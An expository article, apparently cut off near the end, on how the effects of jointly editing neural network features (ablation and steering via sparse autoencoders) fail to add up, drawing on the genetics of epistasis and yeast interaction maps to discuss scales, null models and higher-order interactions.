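# Interactions between neural network features that are edited together

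## What does it mean for the effects of feature edits to add up?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can change its behaviour without retraining it, by altering the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. For example, they might delete the internal signal for a grammatical category, or strengthen the signal for a polite tone, and compare the outputs with and without the change. Researchers often make several changes at once, and the joint effect can differ from the sum of the single effects. This difference is called an interaction. Genes can interact too. A yeast cell, for example, may survive losing either of two genes but die if it loses both. Geneticists have studied such interactions for more than a century under the name epistasis, and some researchers who edit neural networks now use the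 same word and the same arithmetic.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token in the input, the network carries a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) up through the stack. The intermediate values are the model's activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

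$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention heads, which move information between token positions, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read.

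When a model's internal state is a sum, edits add up in that state, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not add up.

Before researchers can edit a concept in a network, they have to find where the network represents it. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations. A feature is a direction that they take to stand for one concept or function. Moving the activation along it strengthens the concept, and the activation's projection onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. This practice assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples,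 such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute and hard to use, since much depends on how one defines the feature. For example, in a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

Finding a direction that works also doesn't show that it is the only one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the same model may also contribute to refusal. An edit to "the refusal feature" therefore changes one direction at one place in the network.

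### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Models seem to hold many more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. The usual tool for pulling them apart is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

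$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, which is zero for almost all features. The vector $v_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the dictionary fails to capture. Standard training penalises both the size of the error and the total strength of the features, which pushes the SAE towards using few features at a time. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a stream of 768 numbers, with 32 active at a time.

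As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, a feature in this scheme has a reading side and a writing side. The encoder determines when the feature becomes active, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes when active. Edits mostly change that contribution, $f_i(x)\,v_i$.

Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they deleted the error terms of the residual-stream SAEs. For this reason, many experimenters never feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the network. They start from the original activation and subtract only the contributions they want to remove.

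### Ablation, steering and joint edits

That subtraction is ablation, the counterpart of knocking out a gene. For a set $S$ of features,

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, v_i$$

Variants replace a feature's strength with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or force it below zero. Ablation also works without an SAE. Given any unit-length direction $d$ and an average activation $\mu$, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses

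$$h' = h - \left((h-\mu)^\top d\right) d$$

which resets the activation's coordinate along $d$ to its average and leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ alone. The two recipes are not interchangeable. Dictionary features overlap, so projecting out one feature's direction also trims every other feature that leans the same way, whereas subtracting $f_i(h)\,v_i$ removes one feature's contribution only.

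Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) include a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and they add the vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. They obtain $v$ by averaging the model's activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that suppress it.

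Ablation and steering can lead to different conclusions about the same feature. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour that the experimenters knew it was tied to, because other features also carried that behaviour. The experimenters chose steering instead, even though it pushes activations outside their normal range. The failed ablations suggest an interaction, since a feature that seems to have no effect when ablated alone may matter a good deal once its substitutes are removed.

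A joint edit applies two or more ablations or steering vectors in the same forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Someone deploying a model may use a joint edit to get answers that are both short and in French, and *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) tests combinations of this kind across four models. Removing a capability nearly always requires editing a set of features. The usual method, according to *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), is to find the features that respond to the unwanted knowledge and subtract all their contributions together. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses a common benchmark that forces features related to hazardous biology to negative values and then tests whether the model's general knowledge has been damaged.

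The largest joint edits come from circuit testing. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is thought to produce some behaviour. To test one, Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the behaviour survived. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 100 units accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, so the test had set almost everything else to its average at once. Marks and colleagues also edited a classifier that guesses professions from biographies and had come to rely on gender. A person picked out the gender-related features and ablated them as a group.

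### The interaction formula

Measuring any of this requires a score, written $g$: one number computed from the model's output. For the prompt "The teacher", a suitable score is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of an edit is the score with the edit minus the score without it. For two edits A and B, the interaction is

$$I = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{A only}) - g(\text{B only}) + g(\text{neither})$$

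Suppose the four measurements come out like this:

| Edits applied | Score | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 10 | 0 |
| A only | 8 | −2 |
| B only | 7 | −3 |
| both | 2 | −8 |

Adding the single effects gives −5, so the additive prediction for the joint edit is a score of 5. The measured score is 2, and the interaction is 2 − 8 − 7 + 10 = −3. The joint effect (−8) is larger in size than the sum (−5), so it is superadditive. If the score after both edits had been 6, the interaction would have been +1 and the joint effect subadditive. The sign of the interaction isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because a superadditive interaction is positive when both edits raise the score.

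Regrouping the terms shows that the interaction is also the amount by which edit B changes the effect of edit A. Edit A lowers the score by 2 in the untouched model, but by 5 (from 7 to 2) in a model that already has edit B. The difference is again −5 − (−2) = −3. If the interaction is zero, A changes the score by the same amount with or without B.

Geneticists compare the same four cases: the normal strain, two strains with one gene missing, and one with both missing. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* explains that any three of these predict the fourth, and that epistasis is the deviation from that prediction. The prediction depends on the scale. If effects multiplied instead of adding, the predicted value after both edits in the table above would be 5.6. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* notes that genetic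 studies have disagreed about which expectation to use.

In real networks, the interaction between two edits can be much larger than the effect of either edit alone. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) examined DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA sequences, and switched off two rows of its weights. Switching them off separately raised the model's loss, its prediction error, by 0.0218 and 0.0064. Switching off both raised it by 2.0400, an interaction of 2.0118 beyond the sum of the separate increases. With both rows at partial strength, the interaction shrank to 0.0528. Because an interaction depends on the strength of both edits and the score used to measure it, a figure for a pair of components means little if the edit strengths aren't reported.

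With more than two edits, interactions can involve pairs, triples and larger groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a group of eleven attention heads whose single effects on a name-completion task sum to 0.67, while removing all eleven changes the score by 1.30. The extra 0.63 combines interactions of every size. To separate them, one measures how the interaction between edits A and B changes when a third edit, C, is present. That change is the third-order interaction. Measuring every order exactly requires testing every subset of the edits, which is feasible only for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons.

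A popular way to estimate the effect of a single edit with less computation is to multiply the gradient of the score by the size of the edit. This method can't find interactions, because its estimate for two edits at the same layer is always the sum of the two separate estimates. Finding an interaction requires running the model with both edits together.

### Pleiotropy is a different question

An edit can also change something nobody meant to change. For example, steering a model to be concise may make it sound less expert. Geneticists also have a word for this, pleiotropy, which means that one gene affects several traits. People easily confuse pleiotropy with epistasis, and textbooks have not always helped. *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics* surveyed thirteen texts and found glossary definitions of both terms in only two.

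Pleiotropy and epistasis require different experiments. To study pleiotropy, one makes a single edit and records many scores. To study epistasis, one picks a single score and records it under neither edit, each edit alone, and both together. Ong and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment on a large scale, steering one behaviour at a time and rating the outputs on 67 behaviours. They describe the results as interactions between behaviours, but every entry in their table comes from a single edit. Such a table can't be used to calculate an interaction, because the formula also requires the score under both edits.

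Pleiotropy, where one edit affects several behaviours, and epistasis, where the effects of edits don't add up, can each occur without the other. Two edits might each disturb a dozen behaviours and still add up on all of them. Or each might affect only the accuracy of French verbs, with the second edit doing harm only after the first. The two phenomena are linked in special cases. *Epistasis from functional dependence of fitness on underlying traits* (Chiu, Marx and Segrè, 2012) considers an organism whose fitness depends on two traits, where mutations combine without epistasis on each trait taken separately. In general, epistasis for fitness can still appear, with or without pleiotropy. If fitness is a product of one function per trait, it can appear only when there is pleiotropy. The link therefore depends on the function that turns traits into fitness. In a neural network, the corresponding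 function is all the computation between the edit and the score.

### Why a linear decoder does not settle the matter

An SAE's decoder is linear: it multiplies each direction by a strength and adds up the results. Ablating two features at the same layer therefore changes the activation by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The effects on behaviour need not add, and *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) shows when they do. If the rest of the network computed a score from the activation $h$ as $g = c + w^\top h$, removing contributions $a$ and $b$ would change the score by $-w^\top a$ and $-w^\top b$ separately and by $-w^\top a - w^\top b$ together, so the interaction would be zero. This rule only has to hold on the activations that the edits produce.

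The later layers of a transformer don't follow such a rule. For example, a common building block of neural networks is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is 3 and two ablations each lower it by 2, the output is 3 with no edit, 1 with either edit alone and 0 with both. Adding the single effects would predict −1, which the unit cannot produce, so the joint effect is subadditive. If the input is instead −2 and two steering edits each raise it by 2, the output is 0 with either edit alone and 2 with both. It is also 0 with no edit, so the joint effect is superadditive. Whether the effects combine subadditively or superadditively therefore depends on the unit's starting input, which varies with the prompt.

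Standard SAE training does nothing to prevent this. Its objective includes the reconstruction error and a penalty for using too many features, but no term for how later layers process the reconstruction. When the two edits are at different layers, even the first step of the argument fails. An ablation at layer 5 changes the residual stream that reaches layer 10, which changes the strength of the feature there, so the second ablation subtracts a different amount than it would have on its own.

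## How do geneticists define and measure an interaction between two genes?

To test two genes for an interaction, geneticists compare the normal strain (the wild type) with the two single mutants and the double mutant. In yeast, they usually score each strain by its fitness, which is its growth rate divided by that of the wild type. The wild type therefore has a fitness of 1, and a dead strain has a fitness of 0. Geneticists cannot measure the fitness that the double mutant would have without an interaction, so they calculate it using a rule called a null model or neutrality function.

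### Additive and multiplicative null models

Suppose a strain without gene A has a fitness of 0.8 and a strain without gene B has a fitness of 0.7. An additive null model adds the losses, 0.2 and 0.3, and predicts a fitness of 0.5 for the double mutant. In a multiplicative null model, each mutation removes a fixed share of the remaining fitness, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the double mutant has a fitness of 0.56, the genes don't interact on the multiplicative scale, but on the additive scale they have an interaction of 0.56 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 1 = +0.06. If it has a fitness of 0.5, the additive interaction is zero and the multiplicative one is −0.06.

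The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so a multiplicative null model for fitness is an additive null model for log fitness. Choosing between the two models is therefore a choice of scale, and the same interaction formula as before applies to the logarithms of the scores. Some studies have instead used a minimum rule, which predicts that the double mutant will be as fit as the less fit single mutant (0.7 in the example), as if one slow process limited the whole cell.

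In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025) argue that a good rule should classify most pairs of genes as not interacting, because most genes have specific jobs, so two random genes should rarely affect each other. They compared the rules on a very large yeast growth dataset. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant had a fitness of 72%, the median double mutant fell 0.8 points below the multiplicative prediction, 9.8 points above the additive one and 16.8 points below the minimum one. Multiplying therefore works well for a typical pair. Individual pairs still varied a good deal, with the middle half of the double mutants spread over 8 to 10 points.

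They also used a simple model of bacterial growth to look for a reason to multiply fitness effects. The model cell divides its protein between enzymes that make building blocks and ribosomes that assemble them, and it grows fastest when the two keep pace with each other. If the two sides have efficiencies $\kappa_n$ and $\kappa_t$, the best growth rate is proportional to $\kappa_n\kappa_t/(\kappa_n+\kappa_t)$. Starting from equal efficiencies, a mutation that halves one of them lowers fitness only to 0.67, because the cell moves protein to the weak side. Halving both lowers it to 0.50. The multiplicative prediction of 0.44 is closer to this than the additive prediction of 0.33 or the minimum prediction of 0.67. A trained neural network has no growth rate to maximise, so this argument doesn't carry over to it. Researchers who edit networks have to find out which scale makes the effects of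 most pairs of edits add up.

### Differences, ratios and triples

Geneticists who use the multiplicative null model measure deviations from it in different ways. Many subtract the prediction from the measurement, and others divide the measurement by the prediction. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, call the subtraction a chimeric formula because it multiplies to get the expectation and then measures the deviation on an additive scale. They proved that, for pairs of genes, the two formulas always give interactions of the same sign, though these can differ in size.

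For three genes, the ratio and chimeric formulas can give interactions of opposite sign. Suppose all three single mutants have a fitness of 0.8 and all three double mutants have a fitness of 0.5. The ratio formula gives an expected triple-mutant fitness of 0.5³ / 0.8³ = 0.244. The chimeric formula starts with 0.8³ = 0.512 and adds 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.64) for each of the three pairs, which gives 0.176. A triple mutant with a measured fitness of 0.2 therefore has a positive interaction by the chimeric formula and a negative one by the ratio formula. When Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 published three-gene interactions in yeast, 12% changed sign.

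Subtraction also hides interactions between very harmful mutations, as *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* points out. If two single mutants each have a fitness of 0.2, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.04, so even a dead double mutant has an interaction of only −0.04. The logarithm of the ratio has no such limit, but it is minus infinity for every dead strain, so researchers have to count lethal pairs separately.

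### What the sign suggests about pathways

Geneticists treat the sign of an interaction as a clue to how two genes work together. The following table continues the example, in which the single mutants have values of 0.8 and 0.7, so the multiplicative expectation for the double mutant is 0.56.

| Fitness of the double mutant | Type of interaction | Common interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative: synthetic lethality | each gene can cover for the loss of the other |
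| 0.40 | negative | the genes support the same vital process |
| 0.56 | none | the genes work independently |
| 0.63 | positive: buffering | one loss softens the effect of the other |
| 0.70 | positive: masking | losing B had already disabled what A contributes to |
| 0.78 | positive: suppression | losing A repairs some of the damage from losing B |

*Genetic interaction networks* (Boucher and Jenna, 2013) uses "buffering" as the table does, for a mutation that softens the effect of another. Other geneticists call a genome buffered when a cell survives the loss of a gene because other genes compensate, and synthetic lethality is the evidence for buffering in that sense. When two harmful mutations have a negative interaction, their combined harm is superadditive on the log scale.

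The classic explanation of synthetic lethality is that two parallel pathways make the same vital product, so the cell can lose either one but not both. Positive interactions often occur when several proteins form a complex that the cell can live without. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *TheCellMap.org*, explain that losing one protein already disables the complex, so losing a second does no further harm. Suppression requires a more specific mechanism. For example, the proteasome, which breaks down damaged proteins, may destroy a damaged protein that still works. A second mutation that weakens the proteasome can leave enough of that protein for the cell to recover.

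None of these interpretations is certain. Boucher and Jenna stress that an interaction implies only some functional relationship between the genes. Their proteins need not touch, and in an animal the two genes need not be active in the same cell.

### The yeast interaction map

*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test of these ideas, a map of nearly all gene pairs in baker's yeast. Robots crossed one mutant strain at a time with an ordered array of thousands of others, selected the offspring that carried both mutations, and grew them into colonies. The team measured fitness by colony size. About 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 yeast genes are essential, meaning that a strain without one of them cannot live. For these genes, the team used temperature-sensitive versions and grew the cells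 at a temperature where the gene still partly worked.

The team constructed about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. Yeast has about 18 million possible gene pairs, and the screens covered most of them, according to *Analysing the yeast complexome*. There were more double mutants than gene pairs because the team used several versions of many essential genes and tested some pairs twice. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, together roughly 4% of the double mutants. An average gene had about 100 negative interactions and 65 positive ones.

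These totals depend on a cutoff. The map uses the chimeric formula, $\varepsilon = f_{AB} - f_A f_B$. The supporting material for *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* gives three thresholds, and the middle one requires an absolute score above 0.08 and a p-value below 0.05. According to the same material, the map's roughly 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs are pairs of nonessential genes with scores below −0.35, whose double mutants usually formed much smaller colonies than either single mutant. By these rules, the dead double mutant with a score of −0.04 would not count as an interaction.

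Measurement noise can also look like an interaction. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* used an earlier release of the yeast data, with about 5.4 million double mutants, to construct mock datasets in which every pair followed the multiplicative rule exactly. Adding realistic measurement errors to these datasets produced apparent interactions. Noise explained all of the variation in the real data for pairs in which one mutation had almost no effect, but less than half for pairs of clearly harmful mutations.

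The map supports the interpretation of negative interactions better than that of positive ones. Among pairs with a negative interaction, 43% of nonessential pairs and 56% of essential pairs had related functions. About three quarters of the positive interactions connected genes whose products seem to work in different compartments of the cell. Costanzo and colleagues trace many of these to general mechanisms. For instance, a mutation may trigger a checkpoint that slows cell division, and a second defect then no longer limits growth. Something similar could happen in a language model when one ablation damages the output so badly that a second can do little further damage. A subadditive effect would then provide no evidence about whether the two features have related functions.

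The meaning of an interaction's sign also depends on how completely the mutation disables the gene. Among protein complexes that yeast can live without, 21% had mostly positive interactions between their parts and 5% had mostly negative ones. Among complexes made mainly of essential proteins, about four fifths had mostly negative interactions and none had mostly positive ones. Each mutation in the essential complexes only weakened a part, so a second mutation could do further harm. One would expect the same difference between deleting a feature and halving its strength.

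A gene's full list of interactions was more informative than any single interaction. Genes that do the same job tend to interact with the same partners, so the team grouped genes by how well their lists correlated. One uncharacterised essential gene had a list like those of genes that trim the ends of messenger RNA, and the team found that a mutant of this gene had faulty RNA processing.

### When a curved scale creates interactions

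In global epistasis, a mutation's effect depends mainly on how fit the strain already is, and hardly at all on which other mutations it carries. A common form is diminishing returns, where a helpful mutation helps less in a strain that already grows well. A curved measurement scale can produce this pattern without any specific interaction between genes. For example, several mutations might each improve an enzyme by a fixed amount, in a cell whose growth levels off once the enzyme is fast enough. Their effects on the enzyme add up, but each new mutation increases growth by less as the growth rate levels off.

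Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated this situation. They gave five mutations purely additive effects on a hidden quantity $P$, calculated $P$ for all 32 combinations, and then passed each value through a levelling-off curve:

$$P' = \frac{(1+K)\,P}{1+K\,P}, \qquad K = 2$$

An analysis that assumed additivity in $P'$ found interactions among two, three and four mutations. One appeared to be a specific four-way interaction between mutations 1, 2, 4 and 5, although the simulation contained no such interaction.

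To separate the curve from real interactions, they calculated each mutation's average effect over all combinations and added these averages to predict every combination. They then plotted the measured values against the predictions. If the scale is curved, the points follow a curve, and specific interactions move individual points off it. They fitted a smooth curve to the points, used it to straighten the scale, and looked for interactions in the remaining deviations. In a simulation with known interactions, the recovered values matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.928, compared with 0.242 when they ignored the curve.

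Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven published datasets, each covering every combination of five or six mutations. Five of the seven had curved scales. In a dataset on an antibiotic-resistance enzyme, straightening the scale nearly eliminated two large pair interactions and reversed the sign of 6 of the 27 interaction terms. Yet interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven datasets, accounting for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation (12.7% on average). Sailer and Harms had picked datasets in which earlier studies had already reported such interactions, so the average may be lower for genes in general. But the scale alone does not explain these high-order interactions.

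The method can also make the opposite error, treating specific interactions as a curve. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated twelve mutations with additive effects and only four pair interactions, and the plot of measured against predicted values curved. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023), in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes*, show that one interacting pair among six mutations can create what looks like diminishing returns. Chance alone can create the same trend. If every combination has a random fitness, adding a mutation to the fittest strain can only lower fitness, and adding one to the least fit can only raise it. Dupic and colleagues recommend first asking whether there is a physical reason to expect a curve and whether a few specific interactions could explain it. They also advise checking that the measurements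 stay within the instrument's range and that straightening the curve makes the model much simpler.

### The same problem in logits and probabilities

Language models have a curved scale built into their output. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of one of them depends on $z$, its logit minus the other's:

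$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $z$ is 0 for some prompt, and each of two steering edits adds 2 to $z$. The table gives the results on both scales for this prompt and for two others where the edits have the same effects on $z$.

| Starting $z$ | $z$ with one edit | $z$ with both | Interaction in logits | Probability: neither, one, both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |
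| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |

The edits never interact when their effects are measured in logits. When measured in probability, the effects are subadditive on one prompt and superadditive on another, depending only on the model's output before the edits. There is also an interaction in log probability, which is −0.46 on the first prompt. The log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" has no interaction, because it equals the difference in logits.

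A probability can still be the right score when it measures something users experience, such as how often a model refuses a request. But someone who finds an interaction in probabilities should check whether it also appears in logits before concluding that the two features affect each other inside the network.

With only one pair of edits, no test can separate a curved scale from a specific interaction if each edit pushes the score in the same direction with and without the other. In that case, some increasing transformation of the scale makes the two edits' effects add exactly. Sailer and Harms could estimate a curve only because they had dozens of combinations to fit it to. But if A raises the score in the unedited model and lowers it once B is present, no increasing transformation can remove the interaction.

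### One reference state or an average over backgrounds

The interaction formula uses the unedited model as the reference for measuring each edit alone, just as geneticists measure single mutants against the wild type. With three or more edits, one can instead average an interaction over all possible backgrounds, including models that already have other edits.

The usual tool for averaging is the Walsh expansion. It codes each edit as $s = +1$ if it is present and $s = -1$ if it is absent. For two features,

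$$g = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_{12}\, s_1 s_2$$

Writing $g_{10}$ for the score with only the first edit, and so on, the coefficients are

$$w_0 = \tfrac14\,(g_{00}+g_{10}+g_{01}+g_{11}) \qquad w_1 = \tfrac14\,(g_{10}+g_{11}-g_{00}-g_{01})$$

$$w_2 = \tfrac14\,(g_{01}+g_{11}-g_{00}-g_{10}) \qquad w_{12} = \tfrac14\,(g_{11}-g_{10}-g_{01}+g_{00})$$

Here $w_0$ is the average score, $w_1$ is half the average effect of the first edit, and $w_{12}$ is a quarter of the interaction. The earlier example had scores of 10 with neither edit, 8 with A, 7 with B and 2 with both. This gives $w_0 = 6.75$, $w_1 = -1.75$, $w_2 = -2.25$ and $w_{12} = -0.75$, so the interaction is $4 \times (-0.75) = -3$.

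For three features the expansion has eight terms:

$$g = w_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i + w_{12}s_1s_2 + w_{13}s_1s_3 + w_{23}s_2s_3 + w_{123}\,s_1s_2s_3$$

Each coefficient is the mean of the eight scores, each multiplied by the matching product of $s$ values. The interaction between the first two edits can be measured both without the third edit and with it. The pair coefficient $w_{12}$ is now a quarter of the average of these two interactions, and the triple coefficient $w_{123}$ is an eighth of their difference.

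The two approaches can describe the same system very differently. Suppose a model has three interchangeable components, and its score stays at 1 unless all three are removed, when it drops to 0. Measured from the unedited model, removing any one component has an effect of 0, every pair interaction is 0, and the triple interaction is −1. In the Walsh expansion, the seven coefficients other than $w_0$ are each −1/8, so each component has an average effect of −1/4 and each pair has an average interaction of −1/2. Both descriptions exactly reproduce the scores for all eight combinations of intact and removed components.

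This difference is behind a dispute over how complicated proteins are. Park, Metzger and Thornton reanalysed 20 protein datasets with averaged coefficients and concluded that high-order interactions matter little because they explain little of the variance. Dupic and colleagues replied that reference-based and averaged models give identical predictions when researchers fit them to the same data by least squares with the same interaction orders, so only the meaning of the coefficients differs. In their simulations, three-way interactions were as large in total as the single effects, yet including them increased the explained variance only slightly.

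They suggest choosing the description that fits the question. An antibody evolves from a particular starting sequence, so interactions measured from that sequence determine its path. Averages are more relevant in a population that constantly reshuffles its genes. The unedited model is the natural reference for someone planning two edits to a deployed language model, but averages make more sense for studying how a feature behaves across many heavily edited versions.

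Averaging across backgrounds can also hide interactions, because positive and negative ones cancel. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* (Martí-Gómez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that squares each pair interaction in each background before averaging. The software can also report how much variance each interaction order explains. The paper applies it to maps with 262,144 versions of a short bacterial sequence.

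### Why two additive predictions can disagree

The choice of background also explains why two additive predictions can differ. One sums the effects of single edits, each measured against the unedited model. The other fits an additive model to measurements that include joint edits, choosing one coefficient per feature to minimize the overall error.

In the example with scores of 10, 8, 7 and 2, adding the single effects predicts a score of 5 for the joint edit. A least-squares fit to all four scores keeps $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ from the Walsh expansion and drops the interaction. It predicts 6.75 − 1.75 − 2.25 = 2.75, which is much closer to the measured 2. But the fit is also off by 0.75 on each of the other three scores, including the unedited model's, whereas adding the single effects reproduces those three exactly.

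Dupic and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the score is 0 with neither mutation, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both. Adding the two single effects predicts 0 for the double mutant. A fitted additive model gives each mutation an average effect of 0.5 and predicts 0.75. It explains two thirds of the variance, although neither mutation has any effect on its own. A good fit from an additive model therefore does not prove that interactions are absent.

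The fitted coefficients also depend on which combinations the experimenter measures. The fit moves towards the summed single effects if most of the data come from models with few edits, as they might in some pooled screens, but describes heavily edited models if most of the data come from those. Dupic and colleagues note that averaged coefficients also change when one adds or removes a mutation in the set. Someone comparing two additive predictions for a language model therefore needs to know the set of features and the mix of edits used in each fit.

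### Where features differ from genes

Genes are physical stretches of DNA, and a geneticist can check that a deletion has removed the right one. A neural network feature is an estimate from a dictionary that leaves part of each activation unexplained, and another training run may divide the same activation differently. An interaction between two features may therefore reflect how the SAE split up a concept, as well as how the model uses it. A yeast deletion can have a similar problem when it damages a neighbouring gene, but Usaj and colleagues estimate that this could affect the interaction profiles of fewer than 7% of the genes tested.

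Features also vary in strength. Deleting a gene removes it entirely from every cell, while ablating a feature subtracts whatever amount is present at that token, so the same ablation can be a large change on one prompt and a small one on another. Partial-function versions of essential genes are a closer match to ablated features, and the yeast map shows that the strength of the mutation matters. In one set of strains with mutations meant to reduce a gene's activity, only a quarter of the mutations lowered fitness by more than 5%, and most of the set had fewer interactions than the temperature-sensitive versions.

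Most features are also inactive on most inputs, and subtracting the contribution of an inactive feature changes nothing. Suppose two features in the same layer are each active on 10% of prompts, independently. They are then active together on only 1% of prompts. If their interaction is −3 on those prompts and zero elsewhere, the average over the dataset is −0.03, which is easy to mistake for zero. Steering doesn't have this problem, because it adds a direction whether or not the feature is active.

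Interactions between genes can also depend on conditions. The yeast map measured growth under one standard condition, and about 1,000 genes had few interactions, though some of these genes may have more in other environments. Researchers can test a model under many conditions more easily, since they can rerun the same edits on thousands of prompts without growing new cells. But a dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs at a single layer, compared with 18 million for the whole yeast genome, and each pair can behave differently on every prompt.

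## Why do effects inside a transformer fail to add?

Two edits at the same layer, however large, can't interact if the rest of the network computes the score as an affine function of the activation, meaning a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. Ma and colleagues measured how far the effects of SAE features departed from additivity in 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. The median departure was above zero in all 57, though often small. For affine functions, the departure was zero to within rounding error.

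Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the interaction between two edits is also zero when the score is a sum of two functions, one for each edit, even if both functions are curved. For example, if the edits change two quantities, $a$ and $b$, a score of $a^2 + b^2$ has no interaction, but scores of $ab$ and $(a+b)^2$ do. To interact, the two changes have to enter the same nonlinear step, and a transformer has several kinds of step where this can happen.

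### The leading term for small edits

Let $h$ be the activation, $g(h)$ the score, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the vectors that two edits add to $h$. For a small change $\delta$, a smooth score is approximately

$$g(h+\delta) \approx g(h) + \nabla g^\top \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ lists how fast the score changes along each coordinate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast each of those slopes changes as the activation moves. Putting $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1+\delta_2$ into the interaction formula cancels the constant, the gradient terms and every term that involves only one edit. What remains is

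$$I \approx \delta_1^\top H\, \delta_2$$

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) derives this for two pathways that feed the same component of a transformer, and shows that the error shrinks with the cube of the edits' size. Halving two small edits therefore roughly halves each single effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter, so the effects of small edits nearly add. Consistent with this, when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, single-feature effects left a smaller share of behaviour unexplained in eight of nine settings.

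The same formula covers edits at different layers or token positions if $h$ contains all the edited activations and each edit adds a fixed vector. Ablations at different layers need more care because the earlier ablation changes how much the later one subtracts.

### Where the approximation breaks

For large edits, the curvature at the unedited activation may poorly approximate the curvature between the unedited and edited activations. An exact version replaces $H$ with its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the activations with neither edit, each edit alone, and both edits. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this version for a component of a transformer and everything in the residual stream that bypasses that component. The interaction therefore can't exceed the largest curvature in the parallelogram times the product of the two changes' lengths.

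The earlier ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, is an extreme case. Its input was 3, and two ablations that each lowered that input by 2 had an interaction of +1. The small-edit formula predicts no interaction because the second derivative at 3 is zero. The unit's curvature is all at zero, where its slope jumps, and only the joint edit pushes the input past that point.

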